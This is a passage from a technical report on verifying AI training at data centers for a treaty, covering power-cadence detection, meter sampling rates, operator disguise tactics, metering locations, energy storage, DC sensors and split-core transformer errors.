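The software divides the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame, it calculates how strongly the power varies at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. It then looks for the path through the frames, with one frequency per frame, that gives the highest score:

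$$V = \frac{1}{N}\max_{k_1,\dots,k_N}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N} L_{k_j,j} - \lambda\sum_{j=2}^{N}|k_j-k_{j-1}|\right]$$

$N$ is the number of frames and $k_j$ is the position of the chosen frequency in frame $j$. $L$ is the logarithm of the variation at that frequency divided by the median variation in the same frame. The penalty $\lambda$, set to 1, lowers the score for large jumps between frames. A training run gets a high score because one slowly moving frequency stands out in frame after frame. Inference may fluctuate more overall, but no single path stays above the rest for long.

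The verifier raises an alarm when $V$ exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that 1% of inference windows would trigger the alarm, and tested 200 simulated training windows at each of six levels of drift. The tracker detected all of them when the typical drift was 0.4 Hz or less, and 96% at 1.5 Hz, the most extreme level. The better of two fixed-frequency tests detected 98% with no drift but only 59% once the cadence drifted by 0.1 Hz. An idealized test that knew the exact statistics of both workloads detected every run, so the tracker's detection rate was at most 4 percentage points lower.

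The formula for $V$ also affects the choice between a cheap sensor and a billing-class meter. A meter that always reads 5% high inflates the variation at every frequency, and so the median variation, by the same factor. That factor cancels in $L$, so $V$ does not change. Random noise in the readings also matters little, because the workloads fluctuate far more than the simulated meter did. A fast, modestly accurate meter is therefore better for recognizing training than a slow, highly accurate one.

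The result depends heavily on how inference was simulated. Ko and Zhu did not model inference, so the researchers built their own simulation from published descriptions of how serving software works. They deliberately made the simulated power fluctuate widely, but never compared it with measured power. A verifier would have to set the threshold again at each site, using periods when it knew no prohibited training was running.

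### The slowest meter that works

The tracker's detection rate stayed at about 90% or higher when the simulated meter took at least two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33% at one reading a second and was no better than chance at one every two seconds. Even at 20 readings a second, lengthening the averaging window from half a second to one second cut detection from 94% to 32%. A meter that reports the average of each successive half-second would just meet both requirements.

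Two readings a second are enough only because of aliasing, in which a rhythm too fast for the sampling rate appears at a false, lower frequency. Readings can represent frequencies correctly only up to half the sampling rate, or 1 Hz here, so a 1.3 Hz cadence shows up at 0.7 Hz. The tracker still raises an alarm because it only has to detect a persistent rhythm, and the false one drifts just as the true one does. Many instruments, however, have an anti-alias filter that removes everything above half the sampling rate. With a sharp filter of this kind, the meter needs about 3.4 readings a second to preserve cadences up to 1.7 Hz.

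A treaty specification should probably allow more margin than this. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* reports that measured swings contain energy between 0.2 and 3 Hz. Capturing the upper end would require more than six readings a second. Ten readings a second, each averaged over a tenth of a second, would cover that range and preserve at least 96% of a swing at any cadence in the table above. Existing instruments can easily do this, since Cheerla notes that grid recorders commonly report 30 or 60 times a second. At four bytes each, a day of readings would take about 3.5 megabytes.

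Faster sampling doesn't help detect runs with long iterations. A run that takes ten seconds per iteration repeats at 0.1 Hz, below the 0.3 Hz lower limit of the tracker's search. A 16-second frame also contains fewer than two of these iterations, so the verifier would have to use longer frames, and probably watch for longer than five minutes to collect enough of them.

The minimum also assumes that nothing between the chips and the meter smooths the load, as batteries or software can. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that removed the training pulses across a whole cluster to protect the grid and the power equipment.

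### Disguised runs and false alarms

An operator that knows how the tracker works could try to hide its training by making it less regular. The researchers simulated eight ways to do this, at 46 settings in total. At 43 of those settings, the tracker still detected at least 95% of the five-minute windows. But one kind of irregular schedule worked much better than the others, and its strongest version hid 73% of the windows.

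A training run lasts much longer than five minutes, which gives the verifier many windows to check. It can't rely on a single alarm, because with a 1% false-alarm rate and 288 five-minute windows in a day, an honest site would cause about three alarms a day. The researchers therefore combined the evidence from successive windows into one running test, designed to have about a 0.1% chance of accusing an honest site. Of 200 runs that used the strongest disguise, this test caught 44% within an hour and 87% within a day. Nearly all of the other 13% would probably have escaped however long the verifier watched.

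The disguise makes the model learn less from the same amount of work, though the chips run just as fast. In a small experiment, the operator needed 93% more compute to reach the same result, or 81% more after careful retuning. Needing nearly twice the chips or time gives an operator a strong reason not to use it, and the extra computing uses energy that other checks might detect. The evidence for this penalty is thin, though, because it comes from a model with 30 million parameters, trained on one A100. Nobody has shown that the penalty is as large for a frontier model.

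False alarms from permitted work seem a more immediate problem. The researchers simulated five loads that had a rhythm similar to training but did not train a model, including a non-AI program running in a regular loop, inference requests sent at regular intervals, and a chip's power-management circuit switching back and forth. Three classifiers that had perfectly separated ordinary training from inference each labeled at least 97% of the traces from every one of these loads as training.

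Some of these could easily occur in an honest data center. An operator evaluating a model on a large set of stored questions may send them through in regular batches. On a real A100, the researchers found that power management produced its own rhythm at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz whenever the load varied. This should matter less at a large site, where the chips' controllers would not normally switch in step. An alarm therefore shows that something is running on a schedule like that of training, and the verifier needs another way to find out what it is. The verifier could keep a list of the known rhythms at each site, but an operator that saw the list might time its training to match one of them.

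### What recordings at a single chip show

Measurements closer to the chip can distinguish workloads in much more detail. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, reached 98.2% accuracy on nine GPU models with only one reading a second. This was possible because each reading contained nine quantities from counters inside the GPU, including power, memory use and clock speed. However, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads, and the operator controls the counters.

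A probe on the GPU's supply cable avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a Rogowski coil around the auxiliary supply of one NVIDIA H200 NVL and sampled the current about ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, including an idle GPU. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data. Training stood out mainly when the chip updated the model's parameters, because this step is limited by memory speed and draws a quieter current than the calculations around it.

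Most of that sampling speed was unnecessary. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the rate to about 38,000 samples a second, accuracy fell only from 97% to 95%. Almost all of the signal lay below 20 kHz, and the phases of training differed most clearly below 200 Hz. The probe cannot respond to frequencies below 34 Hz, so it does not register a one-second cadence directly. Software can still find the cadence by tracking changes in the strength of the faster ripple.

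They also disguised training in four ways, which reduced training speed by 28 to 69%. For each disguise, they tested a classifier trained on the other three. It detected at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises and 48 to 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule that checked for the parameter update raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson used the same kind of probe on an H200 NVL, but the software learned only what the declared work looked like and raised an alarm for anything else. The verifier therefore did not have to predict every possible disguise. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of data at about 200,000 samples a second, including 188 short episodes of training hidden within declared inference. The monitor detected every episode, typically within three seconds.

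It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was busy for only about 28 minutes of that time. With so little inference in the test, the true false-alarm rate while serving could be as high as six an hour.

The method works only if the verifier has good reference recordings of the declared work. Kimpson used one set of recordings to train the monitor and another to set its alarm threshold. When idle time was missing from both sets, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of declared idle time, which an inspector would quickly notice. When idle time was missing only from the training set, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes. It also raised no alarms on declared work, so it appeared to be working perfectly.

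Training during the reference recordings can also make the monitor miss later training without anyone noticing, and a small amount may be enough. The verifier therefore needs to witness the recordings and make sure the operator isn't training during them. The recordings should also be made on several days, because in a rougher test, a reference based on a few minutes of one run flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of its own run. After installation, the verifier can check the monitor by having the GPU do known training, but a monitor that detects ordinary training may still miss a well-disguised run.

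### Why megahertz results do not carry over to a facility feed

The direct current in a GPU's supply cable closely follows the chip's activity, but several layers of equipment smooth out the fast changes between the chip and the facility's alternating-current feed. Although a GPU can change its power within microseconds, its power supply holds its input current steady for one or two grid cycles, as Cheerla explains, so changes in load at the facility take about 50 milliseconds. Sampling the feed a million times a second would record the grid's waveform and the behavior of the power supplies in great detail, but it would not recover the chip activity that the equipment had smoothed out.

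Combining the power draw of many chips also weakens fine detail. If 10,000 chips each have a 1 W ripple, the ripples add up to 10 kW when they rise and fall together, but only about 100 W when their timing is unrelated, because most of them cancel. The iteration cadence still shows in the facility's total power because training keeps the chips in step to within a fraction of a second. The brief patterns that Gargiulo and Kulp used are much harder to align across a building, and a different job on the same feed could obscure them.

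Some faster variation does survive. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes fluctuations of 5 to 30 Hz during the computing phase of training, which might give a verifier more information. But electrical equipment can also produce variations in this range. Cheerla reports that Dominion once recorded a 14.7 Hz oscillation for about two hours, which the data center's owner traced to its uninterruptible power supplies. A verifier that sampled faster would have to learn to ignore oscillations from such equipment.

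The single-chip studies can't replace a facility test either, because one GPU has no other chips to communicate with, so the phase that causes the large power drop is missing. On a single busy A100, the cadence changed the power by only about 0.4%. The evidence still lacks an external meter's recording of a large training run, with a record of which jobs were running. The facility simulation team plans to make one but does not yet have the equipment.

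### What faster readings could reveal

The same signals that identify training could expose an operator's secrets. *Energon* (2025) used power and temperature readings from a GPU to identify the family of a language or vision model with over 89% accuracy, and certain details of its structure with 100% accuracy. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) reviews a similar attack that used high-rate GPU power traces to recognize model families and their variants.

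Attacks on smaller devices have gone further. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) reviews earlier work in which researchers recovered model parameters and private inputs from physical measurements of processors and specialized chips. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) is about recovering a language model's output and its users' prompts from electromagnetic emissions close to the device.

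All of these attacks used measurements taken on or near a single device. None shows that an attacker could recover a prompt or a model's parameters from the readings of a meter on a facility feed, and the smoothing that prevents megahertz detection should make this very difficult. A probe on a GPU's supply cable is much closer to the conditions in which the attacks worked, so an operator would have good reason to resist one.

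A facility meter that takes ten readings a second would still reveal when a training run started and ended, roughly how large it was, and how often faults stopped it. It would also reveal how long an iteration takes, which depends on the size of the model, the amount of data in each batch, and how the operator divides the work among its chips. A competitor or foreign intelligence service could not separate these factors using the iteration length alone, but might learn something by combining it with other information.

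The parties could reduce this exposure by limiting the rate of the readings. By the same averaging formula, a half-second window reduces a 5 Hz fluctuation to 13% of its size and leaves most of a slow cadence intact. The limit has to apply to the meter's output, because the meter must sample much faster internally to calculate power. Both sides would need to inspect the design and confirm that it cannot store or send the raw waveform.

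They could also limit which results the verifier receives. The meter, or a sealed computer beside it, could run the tracker on site and release only the energy total and a score for each five-minute window. The verifier would then receive 288 scores a day instead of 864,000 power readings. It could no longer study a suspicious period in detail or apply a better detector to old data, which matters because so many harmless loads can cause an alarm. A compromise would be to keep the readings in a jointly sealed store at the site, let inspectors examine them there after an alarm, and delete them after an agreed period. That period should be at least long enough for the running test to detect a disguised run, which in some cases took most of a day.

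## Choosing where in the power chain to measure

A meter at the grid connection records everything the site uses, so the verifier has to estimate the cooling load and subtract it. A meter on a rack's supply cable records little besides that rack's power, but a large site has hundreds of racks, and an operator could run undeclared chips on a circuit without a meter. Meters placed closer to the chips therefore pick up less power from other equipment, but they leave the operator more places to hide a load.

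### What each location includes and misses

Every stage between the grid and the chip turns some electricity into heat. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the losses at 2 to 3% of imported energy in the site's distribution equipment, 2 to 4% in the uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), 4 to 6% in the rack's power supplies and 8 to 12% in the regulators beside the chips.

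Operators usually describe overhead by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its IT equipment. At a PUE of 1.1 to 1.2, 9.1 to 16.7% of the site's energy goes to cooling, losses and the rest of the building.

| Metering location | Load in the reading besides the AI racks | What could bypass the meter |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Cooling, all losses, battery charging, offices, other IT equipment | On-site generators, a second grid line |
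| Transformer secondary (output side) | UPS losses, battery charging, other IT equipment, and cooling if it shares the transformer | Another transformer on the medium-voltage supply, generators connected downstream |
| UPS output | Other IT equipment | The UPS's own bypass, circuits without a UPS |
| Busway | Usually none | A cable from the switchboard straight to a rack |
| Rack feed | None | An extra feed, or a rack missing from the verifier's list |

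The main weakness of a meter at the grid connection is that it misses power from on-site generators. After a power line fault in Northern Virginia on 22 July 2026, data centers moved about 3.9 GW of load to their backup systems, according to Mughees and colleagues. Meters at those sites' grid connections would have shown a steep drop even if every chip kept working. Some operators also install gas turbines or fuel cells as a regular supply, to avoid waiting years for a larger grid connection. The verifier would have to meter each of these generators too.

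UPS batteries have much less effect on the energy total. Five minutes of backup for 87 MW of IT equipment takes 7.25 MWh, or 0.3% of what a 100 MW site uses in a day. An upstream meter records that energy when the batteries recharge.

A large UPS normally has a bypass path for maintenance. Sensors on the unit's output terminals record nothing while the load uses that path, so the sensors belong after the point where the bypass rejoins the supply.

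Even a reading taken at the rack feed includes power lost inside the rack. If a 200 kW rack loses 5% in its power supplies and 10% of the remainder in its regulators, 171 kW reaches the chips and other components. The verifier can largely allow for this by re-running declared work on a similar rack and metering it at the same place, so that both readings include similar losses.

### Counting the meters at a 100 MW site

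This example uses a site that draws 100 MW at a PUE of 1.15, so 87 MW reaches the IT equipment. Mughees and colleagues put the power draw of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a recent rack with 72 GPUs, at 190 to 230 kW. The site has 400 of these racks, which use 80 MW at 200 kW each. Storage, network switches and other servers use the remaining 7 MW. Of the 13 MW that doesn't reach the IT equipment, 2.5 MW is lost in distribution, 2.7 MW is lost in the UPS, and 7.8 MW goes to cooling and the rest of the building.

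Forty pairs of 2.5 MVA transformers supply the IT equipment, with ten AI racks on each pair. Each transformer feeds three 1 MVA UPS units. Each pair of busways serves five racks, and each rack has A and B feeds. Every metering point has three current sensors, one for each live conductor, plus a voltage connection.

| Location | Metering points | Current sensors | Power through the meters | Power not going to AI racks |
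|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection (two lines) | 2 | 6 | 100 MW | 20 MW |
| Transformer secondary | 80 | 240 | 89.7 MW | 9.7 MW |
| UPS output | 240 | 720 | 87 MW | 7 MW |
| Busway | 160 | 480 | 80 MW | 0 |
| Rack feed | 800 | 2,400 | 80 MW | 0 |

In this layout, the busways need fewer meters than the UPS outputs and give a cleaner reading. If each group of three UPS units shared one output bar, the UPS outputs would need fewer meters than the busways, because the verifier could meter 80 bars instead of 240 units. The verifier would still have to account for the 7 MW of other IT equipment.

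The number of sensors needed at the racks depends heavily on how the operator arranges the feeds. NVIDIA's current design gives each rack four 100 A feeds, any three of which can carry the load, according to Huntington and Tu's *800 VDC Architecture*. At three sensors per feed, 400 racks would need 1,600 metering points and 4,800 sensors. Two current sensors are enough to calculate the total power on a circuit without a neutral conductor, but a third provides a check on the others.

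Metering only a sample of racks would cost less. *M&V Guidelines* (Traber, Greenberg and colleagues), the US federal guidance for energy-saving contracts, recommends random samples where a site has many identical machines. But an operator that knew which racks had meters could put hidden work on the others. So the verifier would have to move its sensors at short notice, which is practical only if it can fit them without shutting down the power feed.

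### How cooling uncertainty compares with meter error

A ±0.5% meter at the grid connection could be wrong by 0.5 MW in either direction. As with a single chip, an operator can exploit the whole range, so the slack is 1 MW, enough to power five racks. The table compares this slack with the uncertainty about the overhead. It leaves out the extra cooling that hidden racks would need. Including that cooling would lower the numbers a little.

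| What the verifier is unsure about | Slack | Equivalent in 200 kW racks |
|---|---|---|
| Meter reading, to ±0.5% | 1.0 MW | 5 |
| Cooling and building load, to ±5% | 0.8 MW | 4 |
| Cooling and building load, to ±20% | 3.1 MW | 16 |
| UPS losses, anywhere from 2 to 4% | 1.8 MW | 9 |
| PUE, anywhere from 1.1 to 1.2 | 7.6 MW | 38 |

If the verifier knew the cooling load to within 5%, its uncertainty would be about the same as the meter's. That accuracy would be difficult to get from the equipment's specifications. Cooling power changes with outdoor temperature, humidity and the amount of computing, and manufacturers usually quote efficiency for one standard operating condition, as Traber and colleagues warn. UPS losses can also change suddenly, because some units have an "eco-mode" that bypasses their converters in normal operation.

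The verifier could instead meter the cooling supply and subtract it. In the example, eight more transformers would supply the cooling and the rest of the building, so this would take 24 more sensors. An error of ±1% on 7.8 MW is only 0.08 MW. But the operator could then connect undeclared servers to the cooling circuit, and the verifier would subtract their power too, so inspectors would have to trace what that circuit supplies.

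Metering at the busways avoids most of this uncertainty, almost entirely because it excludes the other loads. A ±0.5% error on 80 MW still leaves a 0.8 MW range of uncertainty if every meter errs in the same direction. Comparing a grid meter's total with the downstream readings would still help find racks fed some other way.

### How storage flattens the training pattern

Energy storage between the meter and the chips has little effect on measured energy totals because, apart from losses, the energy that goes in comes out again. It can much more easily hide the iteration cadence by charging while the chips communicate and discharging while they compute, so the meter records a nearly steady load.

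For a load that switches between two levels, the storage needed to remove the swing completely is

$$E = d(1-d)\,\Delta P\,T$$

where $\Delta P$ is the size of the swing, $T$ is the iteration time and $d$ is the fraction of each iteration spent computing. The average power is $(1-d)\Delta P$ below the computing level, and the storage has to supply that difference for $dT$ seconds.

According to Huntington and Tu, each power supply in NVIDIA's first 800 V power rack delivers 18.3 kW and stores 1,200 joules to smooth the current it draws. The table applies the formula to one of these supplies, assuming computing takes two-thirds of each iteration. It includes a 30% power swing, the average in Ko and Zhu's grid model. It also includes a 70% swing because LEM's *The Data Center Power Revolution* describes racks that go from 30% to 100% of full power within milliseconds.

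| Swing | Iteration time | Storage needed per power supply |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of full power | 1 s | 1,220 J |
| 30% of full power | 5 s | 6,100 J |
| 70% of full power | 1 s | 2,850 J |

If all the stored energy is usable, the supplies can almost completely smooth out a moderate power swing that repeats every second, but not a larger or slower one. The power rack also has an optional battery unit that can supply 80 kW for 60 seconds, or 4.8 million joules, which is more than 600 times the energy stored in a shelf of six supplies. An operator that used the battery for smoothing could hide much slower iterations.

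Evidence from real hardware is limited. NVIDIA compared racks with and without storage under the same workload and reported that the storage in its GB300 NVL72 cut peak grid-side power by about 30%, while the GPUs' own power profile stayed the same. This result, which Mughees and colleagues cite, covers only peak power, so it does not show how much of the rhythm remained. A faint rhythm might be enough for the frequency tracker, but the tracker's simulations did not include this kind of storage.

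Power smoothing is becoming a standard part of AI data centers. Huntington and Tu say the aim is a stable load at the rack's input, so even a meter on the rack feed may not show the cadence. At the facility level, NVIDIA has started a qualification program for battery systems that includes Tesla and Hitachi Energy (Vincent, 2026, *NVIDIA's DSX Ready Brings Power and Cooling Into the AI Factory Blueprint*).

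GPUs can also smooth their own power by limiting how quickly it rises or by keeping it above a set minimum. The minimum complicates energy accounting because the chips use extra electricity without doing useful work. In the example site, filling a 30% dip that lasts a third of each iteration would take up to 8 MW. An operator might try to run undeclared work during those dips instead, and the power reading would look the same. This could be difficult, because the work would have to fit into fractions of a second.

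### Restoring the pattern with a second meter

A second meter can recover the cadence if it is between the storage and the chips, so the right place for it depends on where the storage is.

| Storage | Where to put the second meter |
|---|---|
| Large battery on the medium-voltage supply | Transformer secondary, or anywhere below it |
| UPS battery | UPS output |
| Capacitors or batteries in a separate power rack | The direct-current cables to the compute racks |
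| Capacitors in the compute rack | The 50 V bars inside the rack, or a GPU's supply cable |

Alternatively, the verifier could meter the storage. The power going to the load is the power arriving from upstream plus the power the battery discharges. For one large battery, this takes a single extra metering point. The two meters' clocks have to agree to well within a tenth of a second, or the sum will contain false swings.

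The second meter doesn't need billing-class accuracy, because a constant percentage error doesn't affect the tracker. It also doesn't have to cover every rack. A training run synchronizes its chips, so clamp-on sensors on a few randomly chosen racks should show the repeating power pattern of any large run that includes them. The verifier could measure total energy with a smaller number of accurate meters upstream.

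Where there is little energy storage between the grid and the chips, the utility may already have a suitable instrument. Many utilities monitor voltage and current with phasor measurement units. Jenkins (2026), in *Monitoring Oscillations from Large Data Centers*, explains that these units detect slow oscillations from data centers well, but their filters make them miss or distort faster ones. Waveform recorders capture both but produce far more data. Training iterations usually repeat slowly enough for a phasor measurement unit to detect them.

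### The move to 800-volt direct current

A 200 kW rack needs about 3,700 A at the 54 V that today's racks use internally, but 250 A at 800 V. NVIDIA and other companies are therefore developing systems that distribute power to the racks as 800 V direct current (DC). These systems differ in where they convert the grid's alternating current (AC) to DC.

| Conversion equipment | Capacity | Status in late 2026 |
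|---|---|---|
| Power rack beside the compute racks | About 660 kW | Production due to start in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Power center at the end of a row | Up to 2 MW | Deployment expected from the third quarter of 2027 |
| Power block for a data hall | About 4.8 MW | In development, with a version that converts directly from medium voltage expected around 2029 |

These figures come from Huntington and Tu's white paper, which is NVIDIA's own plan. The schedule for racks that use 800 V internally is less certain. *Nvidia 800V HVDC enters production in 1Q27, Delta set for 2Q ramp* (Chen, 2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis expects large-scale deployment of these racks to slip from 2027 to beyond 2028.

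Envision Energy says it already operates a commercial system that converts 10 kV AC directly to 800 V DC at its data center in Ulanqab, China, according to Tom's Hardware's *China deploys 'world's first' 800-volt DC power system*. The system's batteries absorb changes in GPU load within milliseconds, so a meter on the 10 kV side might show little of the training pattern. TechRadar's *Has China cracked the AI data center power problem?* notes that Envision has not published independently verified performance figures.

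AC metering will remain necessary for years. In NVIDIA's hybrid design, cooling, storage and network equipment stay on AC, as StorageReview's *NVIDIA Moves 800-VDC Power Architecture From Concept to Production* explains. Vertiv, which makes 800 V equipment for racks, rows and whole halls, is planning for a gradual change from AC to DC, according to Voice&Data's *Vertiv expands 800 VDC portfolio for high-density AI data centres*.

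Power racks make rack-level AC metering more laborious because each takes 12 to 24 separate 100 A feeds. If each power rack served two compute racks, the example site would have 200 power racks with at least 2,400 AC feeds, and metering them would take at least 7,200 current sensors. The verifier would do better to meter upstream of those feeds.

Power centers would simplify measurement. NVIDIA's design uses four 1.6 MW centers for each 4.8 MW of load, so 80 MW would need 68 of them. Metering their AC inputs would take 204 current sensors, three per center. If each center has a single 800 V output, metering the outputs would take only 68, because the same current leaves on one conductor and returns on the other. A system that supplies +400 V and −400 V with a shared middle conductor would need two sensors per circuit.

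### Measuring direct current

Current transformers and Rogowski coils cannot measure steady direct current, so the verifier needs one of the following sensors to meter energy in a DC circuit.

| Sensor | Can it clamp on? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Shunt | No | Heats up, and has a direct electrical connection to the circuit |
| Hall-effect sensor | Yes, in split-core versions | Its zero point drifts |
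| Fluxgate sensor | Some versions, mainly portable test probes | Cost, and the most accurate versions have an unbroken ring |

A shunt is a precise resistor that carries the whole load current. The small voltage across it is proportional to the current, so a meter can measure the current by measuring that voltage. A shunt that drops 50 mV at 1,250 A produces 62.5 W of heat. LEM, which makes competing types of sensor, points out that heating causes shunt readings to drift. Installing a shunt requires opening the circuit, and the electronics connected to it need insulation from the 800 V supply.

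A Hall-effect sensor measures the magnetic field around the conductor. A magnetic core concentrates the field onto a small piece of semiconductor that carries a current. The field pushes the moving charges to one side, which creates a voltage proportional to the field. This works with a steady field, so the sensor can measure DC.

Simple Hall-effect sensors are typically accurate to about 1%, usually of their rated current. A sensor rated for 1,000 A could be wrong by 10 A, which is 4% of a 250 A load. More accurate versions pass current through a second coil to cancel the magnetic field in the core, and calculate the load current from the current in that coil. Temperature changes and leftover magnetism in the core can still shift the zero point. A small shift adds the same error to every power reading, so it does not average out of the energy total.

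A fluxgate sensor repeatedly magnetizes a core to its limit in alternating directions. A direct current in the conductor makes the core reach that limit sooner in one direction than in the other. The electronics detect this difference and drive a current through another coil until the difference disappears. LEM's *Current Sensing in Data Centers* lists one product range for currents up to 6,000 A with an accuracy of 0.05%, a level typical of fluxgate designs. Sensors this accurate normally need the conductor to pass through a closed ring, so clamp-on versions are usually less accurate.

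The international standard for DC energy meters, IEC 62053-41, has accuracy classes 0.5 and 1 but no 0.2 class like the one for AC meters. A class 0.5 meter with a separate sensor could therefore exceed a total error of 0.5%, unless the agreement required better performance than the class guarantees. The series that includes IEC 62053-41 covers supplies up to 1,500 V. IEC 61869-14 covers DC current sensors that feed meters, and the United States has its own DC meter standard, ANSI C12.32.

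## Choosing a clamp-on or busway sensor

Most circuits in an AI data center still carry alternating current, which the verifier can measure with split-core current transformers, Rogowski coils or busway-integrated sensors. All three can measure current to within about 1% under good conditions. Clamp-on sensors can be much less accurate once installed, because their error depends on how cleanly the sensor closes, where the conductor sits inside it and what other cables run nearby.

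Ratio error is the percentage by which a sensor misstates the size of the current. Phase displacement is the shift in timing between the current and the sensor's output. Engineers give it in minutes of arc (sixtieths of a degree) or in milliradians. A full cycle of a 50 Hz supply lasts 20 milliseconds, so a displacement of 30 minutes of arc, or 8.7 milliradians, is a shift of 28 microseconds.

Such a small shift has no effect on a measurement of current alone. But a meter calculates power from the timing of the current relative to the voltage, so the error in power is approximately

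$$\varepsilon + \delta\tan\varphi$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the ratio error, $\delta$ is the phase displacement in radians (positive if the output runs early) and $\varphi$ is the angle by which the current lags the voltage. If the waveforms are undistorted, the power factor is $\cos\varphi$. A displacement of 30 minutes changes the power reading by 0.18% at a power factor of 0.98, and by 0.42% at 0.90. AI servers usually run at a high power factor, which makes phase displacement less of a problem for them than for many industrial loads.

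### How the gap in a split core causes error

A current transformer never scales the current down perfectly, because some of the current goes into magnetizing the core. CR Magnetics' *Current Transformers* (2001) models this as a circuit in which the scaled-down current splits between the meter and the core's magnetizing inductance. The lower this inductance, the more current bypasses the meter.

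A split core needs joints in order to open, and even well-finished faces leave a little air between them. The air lowers the magnetizing inductance:

$$L_m = \frac{\mu_0 N^2 A}{\ell/\mu_r + g}$$

Here $N$ is the number of turns in the winding, $A$ the cross-section of the core, $\ell$ the length of the magnetic path through the steel, and $g$ the total length of the air gaps. The constant $\mu_0$ describes how easily air carries a magnetic field, and steel carries it $\mu_r$ times more easily. If $\mu_r$ is 10,000, then 0.02 mm of air has as much effect as 200 mm of steel, which is longer than the whole magnetic path in a typical 600 A transformer.

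The missing current is mostly out of step with the current that reaches the meter, so losing it changes the timing of the output more than its size. *Phase compensation method and apparatus for current transformers*, a US patent, explains that the output runs slightly ahead of the true current, and that split cores usually have larger phase errors than solid ones for this reason. If the steel itself wastes no energy, the two errors are approximately

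$$\varepsilon \approx -\frac{X_b}{X_m} \qquad \delta \approx \frac{R_b}{X_m} \qquad X_m = 2\pi f L_m$$

where $f$ is the supply frequency, $R_b$ is the resistance of the winding and everything connected to it, and $X_b$ is the reactance of the same circuit (its opposition to alternating current due to inductance).

The table applies these formulas to the dimensions of a 600 A transformer from *Influence of the Selection of the Core Shape and Winding Arrangement* (Lesniewska, 2021). The transformer has 120 turns, and its core has a magnetic path of 178.3 mm and a cross-section of 202.5 mm². The calculation assumes a $\mu_r$ of 10,000, a 50 Hz supply, a resistance of 0.2 Ω and a reactance of 0.06 Ω. The last column is for a current that leads the voltage, so both errors lower the power reading.

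| Total air gap | Ratio error | Phase displacement | Power error at 0.98 power factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.09% | 11 minutes | −0.16% |
| 0.02 mm | −0.20% | 23 minutes | −0.33% |
| 0.05 mm | −0.36% | 40 minutes | −0.60% |
| 0.1 mm | −0.63% | 70 minutes | −1.0% |

A gap of 0.1 mm is about the thickness of a sheet of paper. Dirt on the faces, a slightly twisted core or a latch that is not fully closed could easily produce one.

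Larger gaps cause much larger errors. *Air-Gapped Current Transformer simulation and accuracy assessment* (Ceron Oliver, Wang and Zeze) simulated a transformer with a series of gaps. The ratio error was almost zero with no gap, about −5% with the smallest gap and −35% with a gap five times as long. The abstract puts the transformer with the smallest gap in accuracy class 0.5, but the results section correctly puts it in class 5, since its error is about 5%.

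Laboratory measurements show the same kind of damage. *An online self-correction method to improve accuracy of split-core current transformer* (Teng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports errors of up to 30.9% in size and 648 milliradians in phase for a prototype with a gap of 0.520 mm. The test was deliberately extreme, but the paper also notes that the gap in an installed transformer can vary with how the electrician fitted it, with vibration and with temperature. A calibration done on the day of installation may therefore not hold.

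Their solution is an extra winding that a circuit switches on and off from time to time. Software uses the resulting small change in output to calculate the sensor's error and correct it. Even with the 0.520 mm gap, this reduced the errors to below 0.195% and 0.295 milliradians. A treaty meter could benefit from such a method, because a loose joint normally makes the sensor read low, which would help an operator hide power use. The evidence so far comes from a prototype.

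### Light loads, saturation and outside fields

Steel is harder to magnetize when the magnetic field is very weak, so percentage errors grow at light loads. At 1% of a transformer's rated current, the field in the core is only a few thousandths of a tesla, according to Lesniewska. Steel makers don't usually publish their steel's properties at such weak fields, and can't guarantee that two cores from one batch will match.

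Transformers for small currents are also harder to make accurate. The conductor normally passes through the core once, so a 100 A conductor provides only a thirtieth as much magnetizing force as a 3,000 A one. For example, the catalog page for SEL's *LINAM CT*, a flexible split-core transformer that wraps around cables, lists the 3,000 A models as class 0.5, the 1,000 A models as class 1, and the 100 A model as class 5, which allows ten times the error of class 0.5 at full current. Other designs do better at low currents, so a verifier has to check the class of the exact model and rating it intends to use.

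A large enough current can bring a sensor's core close to saturation, the limit of the magnetic field it can hold. The core's magnetizing inductance then collapses, and the output no longer follows the current. Ordinary changes in an AI load should not cause this. At full rated current, the field in the 600 A transformer from the table would be about 0.2 tesla, and transformer steel saturates at nearly 2 tesla. Short circuits can saturate a core, but they are too brief to affect the energy total much.

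Direct current mixed into an AC supply is a more lasting problem, because it pushes the core towards saturation for as long as it flows. Ceron Oliver and colleagues cite earlier work by Ripka, in which 50 A of direct current caused errors of 10 to 40% in a low-cost transformer. An air gap makes the core harder to saturate with direct current. It also reduces the magnetism that can remain in the core afterwards, from as much as 90% of the saturation level to around 10%. A properly working server power supply should draw very little direct current from an AC feed, but an operator could conceivably draw some on purpose to make the meter read low. A Rogowski coil on the same conductor might expose this, because it has no core to saturate.

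Magnetic fields from neighboring conductors can also push a core closer to saturation, as *High Precision Current Measurement for Power Converters* (2016) explains, and shielding reduces the effect. The conductor's position inside the opening affects the reading, though usually less than it does with a Rogowski coil. A ring with an evenly spread winding responds almost equally to a conductor anywhere inside it. Split cores are usually rectangular, with the winding concentrated on one or more sides, so their response varies more with the conductor's position.

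### Split-core transformers in billing classes

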